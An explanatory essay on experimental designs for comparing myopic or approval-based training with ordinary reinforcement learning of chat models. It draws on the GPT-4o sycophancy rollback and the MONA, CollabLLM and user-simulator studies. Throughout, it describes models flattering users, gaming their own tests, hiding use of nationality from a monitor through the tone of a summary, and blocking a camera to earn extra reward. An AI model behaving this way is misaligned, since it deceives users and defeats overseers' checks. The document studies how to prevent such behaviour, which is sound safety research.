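# Comparing restricted and unrestricted optimisation of the same user-facing AI model

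## What the comparison is and why it is hard

To compare restricted and unrestricted optimisation, a developer trains two versions of a chat model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, from the same starting point. The developer limits what training may maximise in only one version, for instance by not rewarding long conversations. Different people then use each version, and the experimenters measure how those people fare.

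Such an experiment is worth running because training for a score tends to produce whatever behaviour raises the score, including behaviour nobody asked for. If the score depends on users' approval, the model may learn to flatter them. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or praising them when the facts don't support it. Restricting the training might prevent sycophancy, but it might also do nothing or make the model worse at its job. Very few studies have tested a model with a true training restriction on real users.

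In October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users and build dependency. Testing the factual part of these allegations would require evidence that a particular training choice produced the behaviour, and that the behaviour then harmed people.

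### How developers train a chat model

Most developers train a model in roughly the three stages that *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) sets out. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on curated pairs of instructions and good answers, and it begins to respond like an assistant. The last stage uses judgements about which replies are better, often through reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual method for this, in which developers first train a reward model, a second model that predicts which replies people would prefer.

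Reinforcement learning works by trial and scoring. The model receives a prompt and produces replies, the training system scores each one, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring replies less likely. The score for one step is the reward. It usually has several ingredients. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer. OpenAI gives no formula, but the simplest way to combine such signals is a weighted sum:

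R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is one signal's score for a reply, and each w is the weight the developer gives that signal. Changing one weight can change which reply scores highest, and so which behaviour the training reinforces.

An optimisation restriction is a limit on what training may maximise. A developer can restrict the time horizon, so that training reinforces each reply only for its own reward, whatever happens later in the conversation. They can restrict the source of reward, so that an overseer scores how good a step looks without observing its consequences. They can also cap or remove the reward for engagement, meaning measures of use or liking such as thumbs-up clicks, conversation length and return visits. Telling a finished model not to flatter people is not an optimisation restriction, because it changes the model's behaviour but not the training objective.

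### The ideal experiment

Ideally, the developer makes two copies of one saved model, the starting checkpoint, and trains them with the same prompts, amount of computation and settings, apart from the restriction. Users are randomly assigned to one of the two models. The copy trained under the restriction and its users form the restricted arm, and the other copy and its users form the unrestricted arm.

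This comparison requires two terms from the study of cause and effect, "treatment effect" and "confounder", which a gardening example can explain. Suppose a gardener tosses a coin for each of her tomato plants and feeds the plant if it lands heads. If the fed plants bear three kilograms each on average and the others two, she can estimate the treatment effect, the difference the feed makes, at about one kilogram per plant. If she had instead fed the row along the south wall, sunlight would have influenced both which plants got the feed and how much they bore, so it might explain the extra kilogram. Sunlight would then be a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the result.

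A mediator, by contrast, lies on the path from cause to result. The feed makes a plant grow more leaves, which help it make more fruit. If the gardener trimmed every plant to the same leaf area, she would remove some of the effect she wanted to measure.

For a chat model, write Y(restricted) for how a given user would fare with the restricted version and Y(unrestricted) for how the same user would fare with the other. The average treatment effect is

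E[Y(restricted)] − E[Y(unrestricted)],

where E means the average over users. Nobody can observe one person in both conditions at once, so the experimenter relies on random assignment to make the two groups alike on average. Without it, confounders are everywhere. The MIT Media Lab, in research with OpenAI, found that extended daily use of ChatGPT went with worse outcomes for users, and cautioned that such correlations are not causal. A lonely person may chat more and also feel worse, whichever model is on the screen.

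Random assignment deals with confounders among the users, but not with other differences between the models. The restricted model may also have been trained on newer data or for longer, for example, or its training run may have turned out differently by chance. Random assignment can therefore show that one model is better for people than the other, but not whether the restriction is the reason.

Mediators also complicate the comparison. A restriction on training affects users only through the model's replies, so the warmth, length and accuracy of those replies may all mediate its effect. If the restricted model is also less useful (a loss researchers call the alignment tax), its users may fare differently simply because they got less help.

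### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An accident at OpenAI shows how far ordinary practice is from this design. In April 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI's first statement on the accident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI updated the model every few months. According to the company's later account, engineers typically tested many small adjustments separately, combined them into one candidate and evaluated that candidate for launch.

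The April candidate combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, fresher data and updates to memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. The feedback change included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, report that OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, in which different users get different versions. One version, known internally as HH, stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The rate of return mattered because it had become an important measure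 for the product team.

The offline evaluations, which run on stored test questions without live users, generally looked good as well. None of the evaluations required for launch tracked sycophancy. The only warning came from people who had spent time talking to the model. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it tried too hard to keep conversations going and validated users too much. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the test results and decided to launch HH.

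The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More seriously, OpenAI later said the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night to reduce the effect, and on Monday 28 April it began returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about a day.

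OpenAI says the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As an invented example, suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. With nine-tenths of the weight on the primary signal, the honest reply scores 0.77 and the flattering one 0.63. With six-tenths, the honest reply scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. The flattering reply scores higher once the thumbs signal gets more than a third of the weight, even though each signal's own scores stay the same. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows more generally that, for a fixed reward, stronger optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are over-represented among the high-scoring ones.

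The mechanism is therefore plausible, but it is unclear whether it was at work in April 2025. OpenAI called its account an "early assessment" and published no ablation, which would have meant retraining with one ingredient removed to see whether the sycophancy went away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a firmer account, in which teams inspected the ingredients of HH and concluded that training had weighted too heavily the exchanges users liked, but they describe no ablation either.

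### What nobody could attribute

A developer who can include or leave out each of three ingredients can build eight different models. OpenAI reported that the changes looked good individually and that the full bundle behaved badly, but it reported nothing about the pairs. The review of the individual changes did not require a sycophancy test for launch, so its good results are weak evidence about sycophancy. The thumbs signal may have caused the bad behaviour by itself, or it may have been tolerable until it was combined with the new memory feature. The cause may also have been one of the changes OpenAI didn't name.

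The company's two statements suggest different repairs. In the first, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, which would require optimising for outcomes over a longer period. In the second, it pointed to the balance between signals, which suggests giving less weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An experimenter would need a separate arm for each repair.

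Later research gives good reason to suspect the memory feature. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models agree with a user when they should correct or qualify. Placing a matching user profile directly before the question, with no further training, raised this inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points in a test of 14 models. A profile in the prompt is only a rough stand-in for ChatGPT's memory, and the questions came from a fixed set rather than live users. Still, the effect was larger than the one the researchers got from training. They trained one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against pairs of automated judges. In each pair, one judge's instructions emphasised a value such as empathy or supportiveness, and the other's suppressed it. Training against the first judge produced only 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement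 than training against the second, even with values picked as likely to make a judge prefer sycophantic answers. With values drawn at random, the effect went in both directions.

A model may also be sycophantic before reinforcement learning begins. Yang and colleagues tested saved checkpoints of three small open models on three sycophancy benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. For OLMo 3, the largest jump on the test of agreement with users' opinions came after preference training, in a stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. The study neither confirms nor refutes OpenAI's account, because small models may be a poor guide to GPT-4o and none of the models in the study was trained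 on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from live users. It does give experimenters a reason to measure the starting checkpoint as well as both arms, since both may inherit considerable sycophancy from it, and a restriction that only stops rewarding more sycophancy may not remove what is already there.

The rollback can't serve as the missing experiment, with the older version as the restricted arm. The version OpenAI restored, a March update known as GG, lacked the whole April bundle, not just the thumbs signal. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was also one of the versions that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI went back to it anyway because the company didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

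### What the A/B test could not see

OpenAI tested the model on real users before launch, which is one part of the ideal experiment. But the A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use, and the thumbs clicks were also part of the new reward. A model trained to collect thumbs-up clicks should do well in a test that counts them, so a good result there mostly confirms that the training worked.

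User approval can also mislead. In a study that Platformer describes, users whose chatbot endorsed their behaviour rated its responses more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to ask its advice again. A comparison based on approval would therefore favour the flattering model. The researchers described "perverse incentives" for both users and chatbots.

The *Times* reporters uncovered nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine of those people went to hospital and three died. These cases are a strong reason to run a proper study, but without a comparison group they can't show how many of the crises would have happened with a different model, let alone with a different reward.

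OpenAI has since moved some way from its April practice. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it said that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness beyond whether a user liked an answer in the moment. It also said that it still paid attention to whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness. That may be a good sign when someone returns with a new problem each day, but it is a worse one when they return because only the chatbot agrees with them, and a count of visits doesn't distinguish these cases.

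Suppose a developer avoids these problems. It trains a restricted and an unrestricted model from the same checkpoint, assigns users at random and measures a better outcome than how much users like the model. Some months later, users of the restricted model are faring differently from users of the other. What would justify attributing the difference to the restriction?

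## Arms that differ in how far ahead the reward looks

The restriction explains the difference only if the two training runs were otherwise identical. The time horizon is a convenient restriction to start with because a developer can change it with a single number and leave every score unchanged.

### One number in the objective

Write r₁ for the reward of the first reply in a conversation, r₂ for the second, and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reinforce the first reply for r₁ alone. It uses the return, which adds in the rewards that come later:

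G₁ = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ at 1, a reward five turns away counts as much as one now. With γ at 0, which is called myopic training, only the first term remains, so G₁ = r₁. The conversation still continues and the system still scores the later replies, but each score reinforces only the reply it was given for.

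To illustrate the effect of the discount, suppose a user asks how to appeal a parking fine. If the model gives a complete answer, it earns 0.8, and the brief exchange of thanks that follows earns 0.2. If it withholds the deadline, the answer earns only 0.6, but the user has to ask again and is pleased to get the missing part, so the next reply earns 0.7.

Another user asks for a short speech for Saturday without mentioning the occasion. If the model guesses the occasion, its first reply earns a reward of 0.6 and its second earns 0.5, because the user has to correct the draft. If it asks, its first reply earns 0.4 because it contains no speech, and its second earns 0.9 because the speech fits the occasion.

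| Request | First reply | Reward now | Reward next turn | Total at γ = 0 | Total at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking fine | Complete answer | 0.8 | 0.2 | **0.8** | 1.0 |
| Parking fine | Withheld answer | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | **1.3** |
| Speech | Guess | 0.6 | 0.5 | **0.6** | 1.1 |
| Speech | Clarifying question | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | **1.3** |

Training on the full return favours both asking a clarifying question and withholding an answer, because each gives up a little reward now for more reward next turn. Myopic training discourages both, since the training system uses only the scores, which don't distinguish the two. It therefore favours complete answers, which users want, but also favours guessing over asking for clarification.

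An intermediate discount can combine the faults of a short horizon and a long one. The withheld answer earns a higher return than the complete one once γ passes 0.4, but the clarifying question earns a higher return than the guess only once γ passes 0.5. At 0.45, the model would learn both to withhold and to guess. Different rewards would change these thresholds, but a developer can't assume that a medium horizon will produce a sensible mix of behaviours.

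A more promising fix is to keep the horizon short and change the score. An overseer who realises that the clarifying question will help could score it 0.7 immediately, and the question would then score higher than the guess even at γ = 0.

### The same scores in both arms

That repair is the idea behind Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a Google DeepMind method that combines one-step training with an overseer's estimate of how useful each step will be later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested it in *MONA* by training restricted and unrestricted arms with the same supervision, including the overseer's estimate. The arms differed only in whether rewards from the end of a task also reinforced earlier steps. For the language models, the researchers created the restricted arm by cutting each completed run into single-step episodes before an otherwise ordinary update.

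This study compared reward horizons about as cleanly as possible, but it involved no users. The researchers built three artificial tasks in which a model could cheat by using one step to set up another.

In the coding task, the model turned a programming problem into ten test cases and then wrote a program. A separate, unchanging model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The model could therefore score well by writing correct but trivial tests.

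The researchers ran each arm with ten random seeds, which vary chance events such as the order of the training data. After about 500 training steps, the unrestricted arm typically repeated one easy test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it submitted a program that returned its input unchanged, and tested it only on the numbers 1 to 5, already in order. The restricted arm wrote a program that sorted the list.

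The unrestricted arm earned a higher observed reward, but its programs did worse on better tests that the researchers had held back. Anyone who chose between the arms by training score would have chosen the wrong one. OpenAI's A/B test had a similar weakness.

The underlying model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was already good at such problems, so the researchers prompted it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for learning. Without that prompt, the unrestricted arm still learned to cheat, but the restricted arm learned nothing new. The experiment is better evidence that the long horizon led to cheating than that the short one taught the model to program.

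### Changing one fact to find the cause

In the loan task, the model first summarised a loan application and then decided from that summary alone whether to accept it. A monitor penalised summaries that referred to the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that relied on cash flow could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

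Over five seeds per arm, the restricted arm came close to that ceiling. The unrestricted arm went above it but rarely triggered the monitor, which suggests that it had learned to use nationality in a way the monitor didn't detect.

To check, the researchers changed the nationality on each application and kept everything else the same, including the correct decision. The unrestricted arm's score dropped sharply, while the restricted arm's barely moved. This is much stronger evidence than the high score, because it shows that nationality caused the decisions.

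In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so training rewarded what it should have penalised. The overall pattern stayed the same, so the monitor's score evidently had little influence. The likely cause of the difference is therefore the reward for the final decision, which flows back to the summary.

An experimenter could adapt the nationality test for a chat model by giving the model in each arm the same conversation twice, changing only how much time the user has. In one version the user mentions having all evening, and in the other the user is about to board a plane. A model that gives the parking deadline only to the traveller has probably learned to withhold answers to prolong the conversation. The test needs no participants, so the experimenter could run it before recruiting anyone.

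### More than two horizons

The third task was a small grid world in which an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the researchers intended the agent to deliver one box. The agent could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes in. The researchers tried every horizon from one step to the full fifty steps.

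When the overseer's estimates were perfect, the one-step agent behaved as intended, and cheating became more common as the horizon grew. When the researchers added noise to the estimates, agents with short horizons often failed to deliver any box. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon produced good performance without cheating. An experimenter who tested only the shortest and longest horizons would have missed this and concluded that an agent must either perform badly or cheat.

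The results needn't change steadily with the horizon either. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which a one-step agent scores 91 points and a two-step agent scores −91, because the path that looks better over two steps leads to a bad outcome on the third. An experimenter should therefore train at least one arm between the myopic and full-return versions if the budget allows.

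One run in the grid also tested whether a restriction leaves the starting checkpoint's bad habits in place. The agent started from a policy that always cheated. Myopic training replaced the cheating with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent needed to learn that behaviour from scratch. That is encouraging, but the overseer's estimates in this run came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly, and no chat developer has such an overseer.

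The researchers also report a failed experiment, an auction in which they expected the unrestricted agents to collude by taking turns to win cheaply. The agents experimented with collusion but settled into the same honest bidding as the myopic ones, probably because of problems with the training set-up. Since the unrestricted agents didn't end up colluding, the comparison couldn't show whether the restriction prevents collusion. A user study can fail in the same way, so before paying participants, the experimenter should check that the unrestricted model has learned some of the behaviour that the restriction targets.

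### What counts as a step

Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the model receives a reward or some response from its environment that it could take into account. In a chat, the natural step is one reply. For a model that browses the web, it might be a single page request.

The choice can decide the result. If a developer treats the whole parking conversation as one step, with a single score at the end, the withheld answer earns 1.3 and wins even at γ = 0. A rater who reads the rest of the conversation before scoring the first reply may also reward that reply for what it led to, even at γ = 0. Before training, an experimenter should therefore write down the value of γ, where each step ends, and what the scorer will have seen before scoring it.

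Farquhar and colleagues describe the restriction's effect with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from each action to whatever it influences. Training gives a model an incentive to control anything that lies on a path from its action to a reward that training counts. Every later state and reward lies on such a path under ordinary training, but only the present ones do under myopic training. In a chat, the user's next message is a later state, so a myopically trained model has no incentive to make the user ask again. It may still do so by chance or out of habits from earlier training, because the restriction removes the incentive without guaranteeing how the model behaves.

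It also leaves the incentive to flatter users in place. In the invented GPT-4o example, the flattering reply got a higher score from the thumbs signal than the honest one. Each score belongs to a single reply, so setting γ to 0 doesn't change which is higher. Farquhar and colleagues give this kind of sycophancy as an example of a problem their method can't solve, and they advise combining the method with others that improve the scoring.

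If OpenAI had trained the April 2025 model myopically on the same thumbs signal, it would probably still have flattered people. A shorter horizon could remove only the extra reward that flattery earned in later turns, for instance by keeping a pleased user talking. A study of this restriction should measure behaviour that pays off across turns, such as how many messages a user needs to get a full answer. If it measures only flattery within single replies, it may well find no effect even if the restriction works.

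### People liked a model trained to look ahead

The best-developed experiment with people on this question favours the longer horizon. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, argue that rewarding only the next reply makes models passive, because a model that answers at once scores better than one that asks what the user means. In their method, CollabLLM, a second model plays the user for a few more turns after each reply, and the system scores the resulting conversation for task success and interactivity, minus a penalty for length. The reward for the original reply is the average score over several such simulations, so the long horizon is part of the score itself, as with the rater who reads ahead.

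The researchers recruited 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least eight turns. Each participant worked with one of three assistants: the base model (Llama 3.1 8B), the base model with instructions to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the base model, and participants spent 10.4% less time. They also finished 15.6% faster than people using the base model with instructions, which often asked unnecessary questions.

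These are good results for users, but they don't isolate the effect of the reward's horizon. The other two assistants had received none of the new training, so CollabLLM also differed from them in its training conversations, its reward for interactivity and having been trained further at all. The comparison lacks a model trained with the same conversations and interactivity reward but no look-ahead.

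Wu and colleagues trained such a model, but they tested it only on simulated users. In a document-editing task, they compared a reward based on the immediate reply with rewards that looked one, two or three turns ahead. Looking ahead brought the finished documents closer to the reference texts, shortened the conversations and raised an AI judge's rating of interactivity. The gain in interactivity is the weakest evidence, because interactivity was part of the reward.

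One of their examples closely resembles the speech in the table. A simulated user asked for a function to split a text file into words but left several details unspecified. The base model guessed at them and produced code that failed. CollabLLM asked about them first, and its final code passed every test. The researchers also scored the two opening replies. A judge of immediate helpfulness scored the code higher because it looked complete, while rewards that covered the next two or three turns scored the questions much higher.

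CollabLLM asks for clarification more often than the base model, even when the question is clear. On a separate set of questions, it asked in about 53% of the ambiguous cases and about 28% of the clear ones, compared with 16% and about 10% for the base model. One participant in the user study complained of having to repeat information.

The findings of CollabLLM and MONA are consistent with each other. The MONA researchers designed their tasks so that the later reward was easy to earn by cheating. In CollabLLM, the later reward depended partly on the quality of the finished work. A longer horizon helps users when the later reward reflects what they need, but it can hurt them when the reward only appears to. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for future models whose strategies people can't follow. They don't recommend it for today's systems, where they think people can still detect and correct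 most cheating.

### The longer horizon needs a simulated user

A developer can train a myopic arm on stored conversations. The model writes a new reply to an old message, and a judge scores it without needing to know how the user would respond. Training an arm that looks further ahead requires the user's reaction to the new reply, which no log contains. Developers usually generate that reaction with a user simulator, a language model that plays the user, so the results also depend on the simulator's quality.

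In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) show how much the user simulator matters. They trained copies of one small assistant in conversations of up to five turns, with the same judges, scoring rules and training algorithm, and varied only the simulator. For one copy, they prompted a model to role-play a user. For another, they first fine-tuned the same model on messages real people had sent to chatbots.

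The researchers then asked 283 people to write with pairs of assistants. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the initial model, which is indistinguishable from chance. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulator won 58.1% (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%). It also beat the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator 57.3% of the time. The role-playing simulator had seemed adequate during training, when the assistant's scores against it rose substantially.

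The simulator may therefore explain a disappointing result from a long-horizon arm. It is harder to explain why Wu and colleagues got good results with a role-playing simulator, because they and Suh and colleagues used different models and rewards and measured different things. Suh and colleagues showed participants two replies side by side at every turn, and the conversation continued from the one they chose. This measures a reply's immediate appeal, in a conversation that both assistants have shaped. A clarifying question could easily lose that comparison and still save the user time later. Wu and colleagues gave each person a single assistant for the whole conversation, which suits a comparison of horizons better.

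Suh and colleagues compare single-turn and multi-turn training directly in an appendix. They trained another copy of the assistant on single replies to real stored conversations, with the same judges, scoring rules and algorithm. They evaluated it in two ways, neither of which involved human participants:

- On WildBench, a collection of 1,024 tasks from real conversations, three language models judged each assistant's reply against a checklist. The single-turn assistant won 49.3% of comparisons with the multi-turn assistant trained on the realistic simulator, which is effectively a tie. It beat all the assistants trained with role-playing simulators.
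- In new conversations with simulated users, scored by language models, the multi-turn assistant trained on the realistic simulator came out ahead with every simulator, by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100.

Each evaluation suits the assistant whose training it resembles. WildBench tests single replies to a fixed history, which is what the single-turn assistant practised, while the simulated conversations are closer to the multi-turn assistant's training. The results suggest that looking ahead brought a small advantage at most, and only with a realistic simulator.

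### Holding the training conversations fixed

Even that reading attributes too much to the horizon, because the two kinds of training also used different conversations. The single-turn assistant learned from real users' conversation histories with older versions of ChatGPT, while the multi-turn assistant learned from simulated histories full of its own replies. Either difference could have affected the results.

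Starting both arms from the same conversations would remove most of this problem. The experimenter saves a set of real conversations, each cut off after a user's message, and the model writes several possible replies to each. One fixed simulator continues the conversation from each reply for a few turns, and one fixed judge scores every reply without seeing what comes after it. The experimenter trains the model only on the first reply, using that reply's own score in the restricted arm and adding the discounted scores of later turns in the unrestricted arm. Both models therefore train on the same situations equally often.

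Suh and colleagues recommend short simulated continuations of real conversations for a different reason. Simulators become less reliable as a conversation drifts from anything a real user wrote. They also point out that a model trained with a look-ahead of only a turn or two may never learn strategies that take longer to work. The experiment would then test a short look-ahead and provide little evidence about habits that develop over a week of use.

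The restricted arm also needs enough reward to learn from. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tasks with simulated users and tried several ways of dividing credit among turns. When each turn kept only its own reward, rewards were often so rare that training soon collapsed. This training wasn't purely myopic, because the algorithm still compared each turn with an average over whole conversations, but a myopic arm could easily have the same problem. Its users would then get a badly trained model, and the experimenter might wrongly blame the short horizon. Scoring every reply makes such a collapse less likely, and a training curve that never rises would reveal the problem.

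Fixing the histories changes what the experiment measures. When each arm trains on the conversations it produces, a model that learns to withhold answers meets more follow-up questions, gets more practice at them, and may become better at drawing conversations out. These extra follow-ups are a mediator of the longer horizon's effect, and a shared pool of histories removes them. The experiment then measures what credit from later turns does by itself. Without the shared pool, it measures what a developer would get by adopting the longer horizon in practice.

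An experimenter could separate the two by training another myopic model on histories from the unrestricted arm's training conversations. If its users fare like the unrestricted arm's users, the longer horizon mattered mainly because it changed what the model was trained on.

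## Arms that differ in who supplies the reward and on what evidence

The horizon determines which replies each score reinforces. A developer can also keep the horizon fixed and change the evidence used for scoring. For an approval reward, an overseer judges how good a reply looks without observing its consequences, whereas an outcome-based reward depends on what happened after the reply.

The length of the horizon and the basis for reward are easy to confuse because familiar methods change both at once. MONA combines a short horizon with reward based on approval, while ordinary reinforcement learning often combines a long horizon with reward based on results. Comparing only those two methods would show whether the combination matters, but not whether the horizon or the basis for reward was responsible.

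### Four models instead of two

Combining each horizon with each kind of reward gives four arms. In the table, a₁ and a₂ are an overseer's approval scores for the first and second replies, and o₁ and o₂ are scores from someone who has seen what followed. The last column gives invented results for a shopping assistant.

| Horizon | Reward | What reinforces the first reply | Customers who get a suitable product |
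|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Approval | a₁ | 60% |
| Short | Outcome-based | o₁ | 75% |
| Long | Approval | a₁ + γa₂ + … | 58% |
| Long | Outcome-based | o₁ + γo₂ + … | 50% |

Judging by outcomes helps customers at a short horizon, with a gain of 15 points, but lengthening the horizon then causes a loss of 25 points. A developer who trained only the first and last of these models would see a fall of 10 points and might blame it on judging by outcomes rather than on the longer horizon.

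The developer should compare models with the same horizon to isolate the effect of the evidence, and models with the same reward to isolate the effect of the horizon. Comparing all four models shows whether one choice changes the effect of the other. Here the long horizon lowers the score by 2 points with approval and by 25 with outcomes, an interaction of 23 points. A developer who had tested the horizon only with approval would have thought it nearly harmless.

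The consequences of a reply still affect training in the long-horizon approval arm. The overseer never looks ahead, but the second approval score depends partly on how the user responded to the first reply. Training on a₁ + γa₂ therefore rewards a first reply that leads to a second one the overseer will like.

### How to score a reply in advance

Farquhar and colleagues divide the reward for a step into two parts:

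r = rᴵ + rᴬ

The first part, rᴵ, is what the step earns immediately. The second, rᴬ, is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In the Saturday speech example, the overseer's score of 0.7 for the clarifying question would be 0.4 for the question itself plus 0.3 for the better draft they expect it to lead to.

The overseer can be a person, a hand-written formula or a model that predicts people's judgements. Scoring can happen offline, so it doesn't need to be fast, and the researchers suggest commissioning whole research projects to judge a step. But the score must not use the observed consequences of the step. This rules out the common shortcut of having software complete the task many times from a given step and scoring the step by how often it succeeds.

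The rule exists because an overseer who sees a good result will reward whatever produced it, including tricks they don't understand. If they judge in advance, a trick earns extra reward only if it looks like a good idea. For example, when the assistant withheld the deadline for appealing a parking fine, an overseer who read only that reply would see an incomplete answer, but one who also read the user's grateful follow-up might think the exchange went well.

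Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval, from the safest to the least safe. The most cautious overseer asks whether the step would help if they had to finish the task themselves. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the model carries on, without watching what it does next. The researchers expect this to be the right choice in many cases. An overseer could also consult better forecasters, play out the rest of the task in a simulator, or let the model play it out. The least safe overseer watches the real outcome and scores the step by it, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

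An overseer who rewards steps based on a forecast of the score can still reward cheating. In the loan task, where the model wasn't supposed to use nationality, traders in a prediction market might notice a hidden clue to the applicant's nationality and correctly forecast a high score. The overseer would then reward the clue without having observed any outcome. Because a forecast of the score carries over any flaw in the score, the overseer should ask whether a step serves the real goal.

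### How accurate the overseer has to be

A short horizon need not reduce the model's return if the overseer's estimates are ideal. Let V*(s′) be the highest return still achievable from s′, the situation that a step leads to. If rᴬ equals V*(s′), a model that picks the step with the highest rᴵ + rᴬ gets the same return as one that plans to the end, because the overseer has already done the planning.

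This only helps if the return measures the right thing. In the grid world, an agent could get the highest return by cheating, which meant blocking a camera and delivering two boxes. Farquhar and colleagues therefore took the overseer's estimates from a policy that delivered one box, as intended, and added random errors of different sizes to them.

Large errors in approval made agents with short horizons fail, as the previous section described. When the researchers removed approval altogether, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all. But it avoided cheating better than an agent with very noisy approval, so a bad overseer can be worse for safety than none.

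An experimenter should test the overseer before training. They could have it score stored replies and then check whether the high-scoring ones led to better outcomes for users. This check uses outcomes to evaluate the overseer, but the training reward still doesn't include them.

Random errors are also relatively mild, because they don't consistently favour one kind of behaviour. An overseer who is too easily impressed by confident writing makes the same mistake every time, so the model can learn to exploit it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves the model with an incentive to mislead the overseer about how promising a step is.

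### Cheating returned under a short horizon

The clearest evidence that the source of reward matters separately comes from a variation on the loan task. The model summarised an application and, as in the restricted arm, training reinforced the summary only for its own score. But here a frozen model, one that training doesn't change, read the summary and made the loan decision. The summary scored well if that decision matched the supposedly correct one.

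The short horizon didn't prevent cheating. The model in training couldn't arrange a code with its future self, because a different model made the decision, but it quickly learned to influence that model by making the tone of the summary depend on the applicant's nationality. When the researchers changed the nationality, the decisions changed too.

An example from ordinary training shows how subtle a change of tone can be. An applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, which made accepting her the "correct" decision, the summary said she had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When it described her as English, the summary warned that she had very little disposable income, and neither summary mentioned nationality.

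The researchers also tested how much of the cheating under ordinary training relied on a private code. They gave the trained model's summaries to a frozen model and compared the two models' decisions. Early in training, both did about equally well, so the summaries were simply persuasive. Later, the trained model did much better than the frozen one, which suggests that it had learned to interpret its own hints.

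This result matters for chat models because a user simulator can play the same role as the frozen decision-maker. If a reply's score depends on how a simulated user reacts to it, the reward is outcome-based even at γ = 0. CollabLLM used rewards of this kind. A developer who wants an approval arm has to score the reply before the simulator responds.

### An arm can be too weak to cheat

In real training, the overseer would usually be a learned model with imperfect judgement. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), by the independent researcher Heath, tested such an overseer in the grid world with the camera. Heath trained two classifiers on examples of the agent's behaviour. One estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it was part of cheating. The approval score was the first probability minus the second.

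| Training | Cheating | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (reference) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| Short horizon, perfect approval (reference) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| Short horizon, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The reference figures come from the MONA team's released results, so they aren't an independent repetition of the training. The last row is Heath's own run. Judged only by cheating, it seems as safe as perfect approval, but the agent behaved as intended in fewer than one in eight attempts. In most of the others, it apparently neither cheated nor behaved as intended.

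Blocking the camera and then delivering both boxes takes more skill than delivering one box. An agent that can rarely deliver even one has little opportunity to cheat, regardless of what its training rewards.

Heath's run also lasted only 1,536 training steps, while the original runs lasted about a million. Most of the new configurations had one random seed, and all of them used the same toy environment. Heath says that with more training the agent might have learned the task or learned to cheat, and warns that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach it anything.

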